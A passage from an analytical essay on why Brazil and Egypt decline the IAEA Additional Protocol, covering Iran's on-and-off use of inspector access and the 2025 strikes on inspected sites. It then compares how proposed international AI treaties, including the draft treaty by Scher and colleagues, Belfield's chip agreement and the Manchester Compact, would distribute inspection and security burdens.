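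Argüello interviewed Brazilian officials, academics and military personnel that July for *Brazilian Responses to the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review*. They welcomed the promise of non-use and the commitment to the test ban, but doubted that the United States would stay committed to disarmament for long. The government's position on the protocol did not change. Brazil's one concession came at the review conference in May, when it chose not to block a text that encouraged all states to adopt protocols but did not require Brazil to do anything. Two years later, its defence ministry published the stricter version of the disarmament condition.

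According to Hibbs, American officials also held talks with Brazil in 2008 and again in early 2012 to encourage it to accept a protocol. These efforts failed both before and after New START.

Brazil can fairly object that 2010 was a poor test. The US Senate never ratified the test ban, and most of the thirteen steps Zaluar named remained undone. If Knopf is right that policies matter more than numbers, other steps would have been more likely to persuade Brazil than a treaty that trimmed two large arsenals. The doubts Argüello recorded about whether American commitment would last also proved justified.

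The United States did offer some of the policy signals that Choubey had recommended in 2008, including an official review that gave nuclear weapons a smaller role. If disarmament had been Brazil's main obstacle, Brazil might have responded with a small step of its own, such as saying which further measures would lead it to sign. Its failure to do so is evidence against this explanation, though a single episode can't settle the matter.

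The American protocol provides a second test. Hibbs writes that the United States agreed in 1998 to conclude one because it needed to show goodwill to the many states that had criticised the model text during the negotiations. It took effect in January 2009 and made the inspection burden slightly less unequal. Neither Brazil nor Egypt reconsidered in response, and the protocol's national security exclusion gave them good reason to be unimpressed.

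### What each explanation predicts

If unfairness is the cause, a refusal should soften when the other side gives ground. The rival explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Brazil | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest at unfairness | Refusal softens when others accept more duties | It did not soften in 2010 | Untested, because Israel has not moved |
| Bargaining leverage | The government names a price that the other side can pay | No price named | A clear price, which only Israel can pay |
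| Secrecy | Resistance to inspectors comes before the complaint | Good fit | Poor fit, since Egypt had no sensitive plants and refused before the IAEA's 2004 inquiry |
| Regional rivalry | The government waits for its rival | Poor fit, since Argentina has been waiting for Brazil | Good fit, though Jordan signed |
| Domestic politics | Refusal changes with the government | It outlasted five presidents | It outlasted Hosni Mubarak |

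In 2012 Hibbs thought the holdouts might not sign until their leaders changed and the long-serving officials who "own" the issue left. He suggested that a new Egyptian government could drop its opposition and that Dilma Rousseff, then Brazil's president, might see the matter differently from Lula. Both countries have since changed leaders more than once, and neither has signed. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, sought close relations with Washington and had little interest in disarmament campaigns, yet Brazil kept refusing. This suggests that Brazil's refusal probably depends more on permanent institutions than on who is president.

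In Brazil the most likely institution is the military. Hibbs identified the defence ministry, and especially the armed forces, as the source of opposition to the protocol. He also reported that some military personnel privately favoured keeping a nuclear weapons option, although the foreign ministry denied any such ambition. In 2009 Vice-President José Alencar publicly defended the idea of a Brazilian bomb. Brazil's constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes, and no evidence suggests that his remark became policy. But officers who want to keep a weapons option have a reason to dislike the protocol that is unrelated to fairness.

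Hibbs also mentions a more mundane worry, that a protocol would let the IAEA ask about waste from Brazil's old nuclear work and that the resulting negotiations could be politically damaging. South Korea's experience shows that this fear is realistic. From 1994, the IAEA received information about undeclared experiments there, but for nearly a decade South Korea denied them and refused access to the laser equipment involved. Six months after South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004, the agency told its Board that the country had failed to declare enrichment and plutonium separation. Canada and Sweden also disclosed old unreported work when they adopted protocols, but suffered no lasting harm.

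Workload could be another obstacle and could explain a delay, but it cannot explain why a country with Brazil's resources has refused the protocol for nearly thirty years. Argentine officials told American counterparts that compiling the expanded declaration might be a bigger barrier for their country than politics, and Hibbs notes that states with complex fuel cycles needed five years or more to implement the protocol.

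Kassenova thinks Brazil and Argentina care more about keeping their access to technology than about disarmament. Brazil's behaviour supports this view. In 2011 it accepted new supplier rules once they recognised ABACC, a concession on access rather than disarmament.

Brazil also objected to the IAEA's plan to evaluate each state as a whole, using all available information. It feared that the agency would rely on foreign intelligence and on subjective judgements about how cooperative a government was. In 2014, after long consultations, the IAEA confirmed that the plan created no new obligations and would not substitute for the protocol. That answered Brazil's main concerns, according to Kassenova, and its diplomats praised the process, even though the nuclear-weapon states had offered no disarmament in exchange. Brazil can apparently accept changes in verification when it has a say in the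 rules and they stay within its existing commitments, but the protocol would go beyond those commitments.

A broader theory emphasises American influence. *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement* (Gibbons 2022) compares decisions on the protocol in Japan, Indonesia and Egypt. According to Shaw (2022) in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, Gibbons argues that states join non-proliferation agreements when the United States presses them to, and that the pressure works better the more closely a state is tied to the American-led order. Ordinary diplomacy may be enough with a close partner, while other states need inducements or threats. Japan and Indonesia accepted the protocol. Gibbons attributes Egypt's lack of interest to anti-American feeling and a rejection of US leadership under Mubarak.

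The theory accounts for the division among the six enriching states, and for Mexico, whose economy depends heavily on the United States. It explains Egypt less well. Mubarak's government had close ties to the United States, measured by the well over a billion dollars a year it received in American military aid, but it still refused the protocol. Egypt also kept this policy after he fell in 2011. Resentment of the United States may well be part of the explanation, but much of it concerns American support for Israel, so it is hard to distinguish from Egypt's stated complaint.

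American and Russian nuclear cuts on the scale of those agreed in 2010 almost certainly would not have changed Brazil's answer. A much larger change might have. If the United States had ratified the test ban and all five nuclear-weapon states had begun dismantling warheads under IAEA inspection, Brazil's diplomats would have lost the argument that wins them the most sympathy. The navy would then have had to oppose the protocol openly on grounds of secrecy, and managed access could answer many of its objections. Even then, Brazil would perhaps have been as likely to refuse as to sign.

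For Egypt, disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states would probably have made little difference while Israel kept its arsenal. If Israel joined the NPT and opened Dimona, Egypt would have strong reasons to sign, including its interest in having inspectors search Israel thoroughly for anything undeclared. But it might still refuse. Hibbs reports that some diplomats consider Egypt opposed in principle to any further verification, and that its officials mention Israel only sometimes.

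### Iran's use of the protocol

Brazil and Egypt have never given the IAEA the access the protocol provides for. Iran has granted that access twice and withdrawn it twice, each time for a recognisable political purpose.

| Date | Iran's step | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | Signed the protocol and began applying it voluntarily | The IAEA had exposed eighteen years of undeclared work, and Iran wanted to keep its case out of the UN Security Council |
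| February 2006 | Stopped applying it | The IAEA's Board had just voted to report Iran to the Council |
| January 2016 | Applied it again | Other governments lifted sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal |
| February 2021 | Stopped again | The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions |

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal came closer to a proper exchange for the protocol than anything offered to Brazil or Egypt. Iran would apply the protocol at once and, by October 2023, seek its parliament's approval to make it permanent. At the same point, the US administration would ask Congress to repeal sanctions permanently. The United States withdrew before then, and Iran never ratified the protocol.

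Iran openly used its later steps as pressure. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the protocol's inspections if sanctions relief did not come by a set deadline. When the deadline passed, Iran let IAEA cameras keep recording but withheld the recordings, saying it would hand them over only if sanctions ended. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras.

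Withdrawing access gave Iran more leverage than Brazil or Egypt has ever had, because other governments already relied on that access. Each month without it left a gap in the IAEA's knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made, which inspectors could not fully close later. But the pressure did not bring back the sanctions relief. It gave American and Israeli officials more reason to suspect Iran and made any later agreement harder to verify. Withdrawing access works as a threat only while the other side believes that making concessions will restore what it lost.

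Access that a government can end at will is also less useful while it lasts. Hibbs describes informal "transparency visits" that Iran allowed to a few suspected sites in the 1990s. Iran arranged the visits in advance, and the IAEA found no violations, although Iran was concealing nuclear work throughout that decade. Hibbs argues that visits that depend on a state's goodwill are less effective than those it is legally required to accept. Brazil and Egypt have been more consistent. They refuse the additional inspections but have never used the ones they accepted to bargain, so the IAEA can plan on them.

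### After the attacks on inspected sites

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and facilities at Isfahan. Inspectors had been visiting all three places. Israel also hit two centrifuge workshops, at Karaj and in Tehran, that the IAEA had monitored under the 2015 nuclear deal. The protocol would give inspectors access to workshops of this kind in Brazil.

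Iran accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for the attack, and in early July it passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, which it had measured regularly until the war. In September Egypt, despite its objections to the protocol, helped broker an agreement in Cairo to resume inspections, but Iran had declared it void by the end of November.

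The attacks give governments that are reluctant to accept more inspection a new argument against it. A protocol requires a map of every building on a nuclear site and the addresses of centrifuge workshops, both of which would be useful to an enemy. Brazil made a version of this argument in May 2026, when it warned against treating safeguarded sites as legitimate targets.

Inspection probably did not help the attackers much. Israel had extensive intelligence on Iran, and its agents stole a large part of the country's nuclear archive in 2018. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it, and Western intelligence agencies found Fordow before Iran told the IAEA about it in 2009. Secrecy did not protect Syria either. Israel destroyed its hidden reactor in 2007, as it had destroyed an inspected one in Iraq in 1981. In each case Israel acted because it believed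 the government was working towards a bomb, and a protocol is one of the few ways a state can dispel that belief.

Openness makes a country safer only if its potential enemies accept what inspectors find, so the attacks also weaken the argument, which supporters make to hesitant governments, that the protocol will make them safer. Iran is an imperfect example, since it had stopped applying the protocol four years earlier and was enriching far beyond any civilian need. Iraq is a more troubling example, because Israel bombed its reactor even though the IAEA had found no diversion there. For Brazil, which has no neighbour likely to attack it, this is mostly a matter of principle. Egypt borders Israel, which carried out all three campaigns, though the two have been at peace since 1979 and Egypt has no enrichment plant to bomb.

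Governments could answer this objection without dismantling any warheads, by promising not to attack sites that inspectors visit. India and Pakistan have had such an agreement since 1991 and exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January. The treaty creating the African nuclear-weapon-free zone also forbids its parties to attack nuclear installations in the zone, but Egypt has not ratified it, and it would not bind Israel.

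## Unequal inspection and security duties in proposed AI agreements

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI borrow from the NPT and the IAEA, so they may also reproduce the inequality that Brazil and Egypt object to. No international agreement yet provides for inspections of AI data centres, so no government has refused them on grounds of fairness. But some proposals are detailed enough to assess whether the two countries' reasons for declining the Additional Protocol would apply to them.

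Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Most proposals therefore try to control the chips, limit the number of calculations in a training run (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), or protect the weights from theft.

### Who would carry the burden

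The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, an American non-profit, expects AI much more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. A cluster at that limit would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban.

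*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set standards for the most advanced models and monitor whether developers met them, perhaps later inspecting the largest data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make the best AI chips would sell large quantities only to states the agency had found compliant.

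The Manchester Compact has government backing but few details so far. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced it on 30 November 2026 as an aim for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, disclosing risks and incidents, letting independent experts check developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

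| | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every party, including the United States and China | Participating states and their developers, probably US allies without China | Not yet specified |
| Who is inspected | All large chip clusters, and researchers in related fields | Developers and the largest data centres | AI developers |
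| Who keeps advanced systems | Owners of existing models; nobody may train new ones on that scale | Developers in compliant states | Not yet specified |
| What others receive | Chips they may use under monitoring | Chips, and help with skills and computing | The British institute's expertise |
| Who pays | The United States and China at first | No funding scheme for the agency | Not yet specified |

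Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the Compact needs the United States and China to join.

### An undelivered promise

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the easiest to test against the Brazilian and Egyptian objections because it has numbered articles, like a treaty.

Brazil's complaint about unkept disarmament promises would apply much less to the draft, because the United States and China would have to stop when everyone else did. Article IV sets the same training limits for all parties. Article V gives each party 120 days to move its large clusters into declared facilities, where foreign inspectors would check them. The NPT does not require the nuclear powers to accept such inspections.

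The draft would still preserve an existing lead. Owners could keep running models trained before the treaty, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A Brazilian laboratory could not train a new model on that scale during the halt, which would perhaps last decades. The treaty's starting date would work rather like the NPT's cutoff of 1 January 1967. But the divide would be less severe than the nuclear one, because developers have published the weights of many of these models and anyone with the necessary chips can use them.

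The leading states also promise little in return. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and parties could normally buy chips from one another. But no article obliges the United States or China to share a model, and under Article XIII parties gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Selling chipmaking equipment would require the consent of both governments. Brazil has faced similar restrictions on enrichment technology.

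### Outsiders without duties

Egypt objects that Israel escapes the NPT's duties by staying outside it. The draft is far harsher on outsiders than the NPT is. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. Article XII would let any party sabotage or even bomb facilities where an outsider was trying to build superintelligence, though only as a last resort. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and accept inspection, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

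A friendly state outside the agreement might still get more lenient treatment. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would rule on violations by consensus, so either government could block a finding against a state it wanted to protect. Article XII would let other parties act without waiting for the council, but this would be of little use to a country that couldn't disable a distant data centre. Egypt's warning about "proliferation to friendly states" would apply here too.

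### Exposure of secrets

Article IV requires the state to report all the code and data for a training run between the two thresholds. An American and a Chinese inspector must then approve the run in writing at the site. They may not remove data or storage devices. But Article X requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, which would run their own verification. No other party has this privilege. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, work for the agency and must keep what they see confidential.

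Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, for example, uses supercomputers to interpret seismic surveys, and the draft counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster. Petrobras might have to declare what it was running, and inspectors might repeat some of the work to check the declaration. American and Chinese oil companies compete with Petrobras, so Brazil would have a commercial reason to object even if it had no interest in building advanced AI.

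Scher and colleagues allow something like managed access. Article VII lets the technical body use more automated monitoring, and give foreign inspectors less physical access, at sites that are sensitive for national security. This is fairer than the exclusion in the US Additional Protocol because any party could in principle benefit and some verification would continue. But Scher and colleagues admit that treating sites differently could make the agreement less viable if governments saw it as unfair.

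The rules for challenge inspections are the most unequal part of the draft. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. As a result, only the United States and China could veto a challenge inspection on their own territory. The two governments would watch each other by other means, but Brazil would have to trust their conclusions. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no one has ever carried out a challenge inspection under that treaty.

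### A voluntary measure turned into a condition

Brazil and Egypt could refuse the Additional Protocol because it needed their signatures. An amendment to the NPT likewise binds only the states that ratify it. States that joined the draft AI treaty would lose that choice, because Article XIV would let the Executive Council amend the treaty alone and bind every party to the change. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore those recommendations.

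Leaving would also be hard. A state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain exposed to Article XII afterwards.

Scher and colleagues want few governments to control amendments so that the rules can change quickly. This is a serious argument, because governments took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the model protocol, and AI rules could become useless in far less time. But the draft already allows its technical body to tighten the limits for thirty days in an emergency, so speed alone doesn't explain why only two governments should have a vote on permanent changes.

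Scher and colleagues also cite the model Additional Protocol, which Brazil and Egypt reject, as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers. Their draft would put such powers into the original treaty, so there would be no separate, optional agreement to refuse later. A reluctant government would have to object before joining, when it could still bargain.

Belfield's chip agreement states the condition explicitly, much as President Bush's 2004 proposal did for nuclear equipment. Belfield concedes that critics could accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of creating an "unfair divide", and thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. The defence is that the United States already restricts chip exports, so the agreement would at least give a country that is now cut off a way to regain access.

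Such a condition might work better for chips than it did for reactors. Egypt could turn to Russia for a nuclear power station, but far fewer suppliers make advanced chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use nuclear product, compared with one to three companies at many steps of chip production. The main alternative is China's growing chip industry. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agreement, so buyers refused chips elsewhere could turn to Chinese suppliers. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes China, which would largely remove that option.

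### What AI researchers take from the nuclear record

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they use it as much for warnings as for models to copy. The best-known warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous atomic work under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected. One study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will also look unfair to its rivals.

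The same study argues that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. On this account, the treaty came more from the superpowers' shared interest than from concern for fairness to other states. Hatz also reports the criticism that plans relying on a "club" of advanced states risk dividing the world as the nuclear regime did. One response, called NPT+, would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a way of sharing the benefits.

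*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is too generous in presenting the NPT and the IAEA as a system whose rules governments have agreed, enforced and verified, because it leaves out the unverified promise to disarm. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more careful. It rates the IAEA's legitimacy as adequate because states consented to the system, but finds that non-nuclear-weapon states have little control over how others enforce it. Brazil's complaint depends on the same distinction between consent and control, since it joined the NPT freely but still objects to how the treaty works.

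*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests building restraint around an American-Chinese agreement, with each power bringing in its allies. It warns that this would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI. The nuclear record suggests it could be hard even now, since Egypt has taken American military aid for decades without accepting the protocol, and Saudi Arabia obtained an American nuclear agreement on its own terms. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), most states are not directly involved in international discussion of AI rules. Its strongest argument for including them is that a system that does not cover the world will not work.

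### What Brazil, Egypt and their partners have said

Brazil's recent statements on AI are mainly about sovereignty and access. In June 2026, President Lula called for multilateral governance of AI and argued that countries must be able to choose their own path of technological development (Inversor Latam, *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). At that month's G7 summit in France, he defended the digital sovereignty of developing countries and demanded that large technology companies act responsibly (Brasil de Fato, *No G7, Lula defende soberania digital do Sul Global*, 2026). In a November text, he insisted that these companies cannot override national sovereignty (The Rio Times, *Lula Text Says Big Tech Power Is a Threat*, 2026).

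Lula's adviser Celso Amorim made a complaint closer to the nuclear one. According to Patrick's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026), Amorim told a conference in Rio de Janeiro that the two regions were watching a contest between the United States and China, and that developing countries should respond through BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

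Egypt joined BRICS in 2024. At the group's July 2025 summit in Rio, its leaders called in a statement on AI for a central role for the United Nations, respect for national sovereignty and a greater voice for developing countries. Egypt has therefore publicly supported wider representation, but the statement does not show how Egypt would view inspectors in data centres.

China also appeals to fairness. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping warned that AI must not create a new "historical injustice" and announced initiatives for developing countries, according to Brasil de Fato's *Xi Jinping pede que IA não crie ‘nova injustiça histórica’* (2026). The draft by Scher and colleagues would give only two governments a veto, and China is one of them, so it might have to choose between keeping that veto and claiming to speak for the other countries.

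In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says two rival groups of supporters followed, one led by the United States and Morocco with about 70 countries and the other by China and Zambia with about 80. Membership tends to divide richer countries from poorer ones. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds a similar difference in priorities, with advanced countries concentrating on breakthroughs, competition and security, and developing countries on getting the technology and learning to use it. It adds that there is no systematic international arrangement for AI development assistance.

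None of these statements by Brazil, Egypt or BRICS rejects training limits or chip inspections, but they suggest that both governments would ask what they would receive and who would make the rules. The Manchester Compact has no public answer to either question yet. Brazil can raise these questions as a G20 member, while Egypt is represented in the G20 only through the African Union.

### Counting chips and counting uranium

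Even a fair AI agreement would be harder to verify than the NPT in some respects.

| | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, and the calculations they perform |
| Evidence of secret work | Particles that cling to surfaces for years | Electricity use, heat, sales records and witnesses |
| Amount needed for a dangerous result | Roughly constant | Falls as training methods improve |
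| Copying | Impossible | Easy, once someone has the weights |
| Who holds the most sensitive items | Mostly governments | Mostly companies |

As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable AI models with less computing, a problem that IAEA inspectors do not have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began would need less than 10²² a little over four years later, and its developer would no longer have to report the training run. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods and chips, ask researchers what they are working on and place auditors in some organisations. The Additional Protocol does not restrict research.

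Chips make up for some of this. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the few companies that make the most advanced chips could track each one from the factory. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is fairly optimistic for this reason. In Hatz's summary of the argument, governments could reduce the difficulties to a level they have handled in nuclear treaties if they concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early.

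### The strong may refuse first

The duty to protect weights falls on the companies with the most capable models, which are mainly American and Chinese. Belfield describes five levels of security, from basic protection to defences against the most capable governments. In September 2024 no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The upper levels would require help from national intelligence agencies. Brazil and Egypt would bear little of the cost of this security and would benefit if it kept dangerous models away from criminals.

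They might still dislike the result, because the security that stops thieves also keeps the best models in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. A government that wants to develop technology independently could make that argument in good faith, though the argument is weakest for models that would help someone build a biological weapon.

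Inspection can also conflict with keeping model weights secure. Belfield notes that outside testers might need access to the weights, and everyone with access is another possible source of a leak. This gives the owners of the best models both a real reason and an excuse to keep inspectors out. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect trade secrets. Belfield thinks American fear of Chinese spying could keep China out of an AI agency.

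The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would demand the most of the United States and China, the two governments it would put in charge. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that, in mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to accept the agreement. The United States or China is more likely than Brazil or Egypt to refuse such a treaty at the outset.

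Model weights also change how much a single refusal matters. The IAEA can confirm that a state has shipped its uranium abroad, but no inspector can confirm that nobody kept a copy of a model's weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that developers have already released, and would forbid only large-scale retraining. A country with few chips could refuse inspection without adding much danger, whereas one careless company in California could endanger everyone. But if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal, other governments could not tolerate a refusal by a country with many chips the way they have tolerated Brazil's and Egypt's since 1997. They would have to offer that country better terms or force it to comply.
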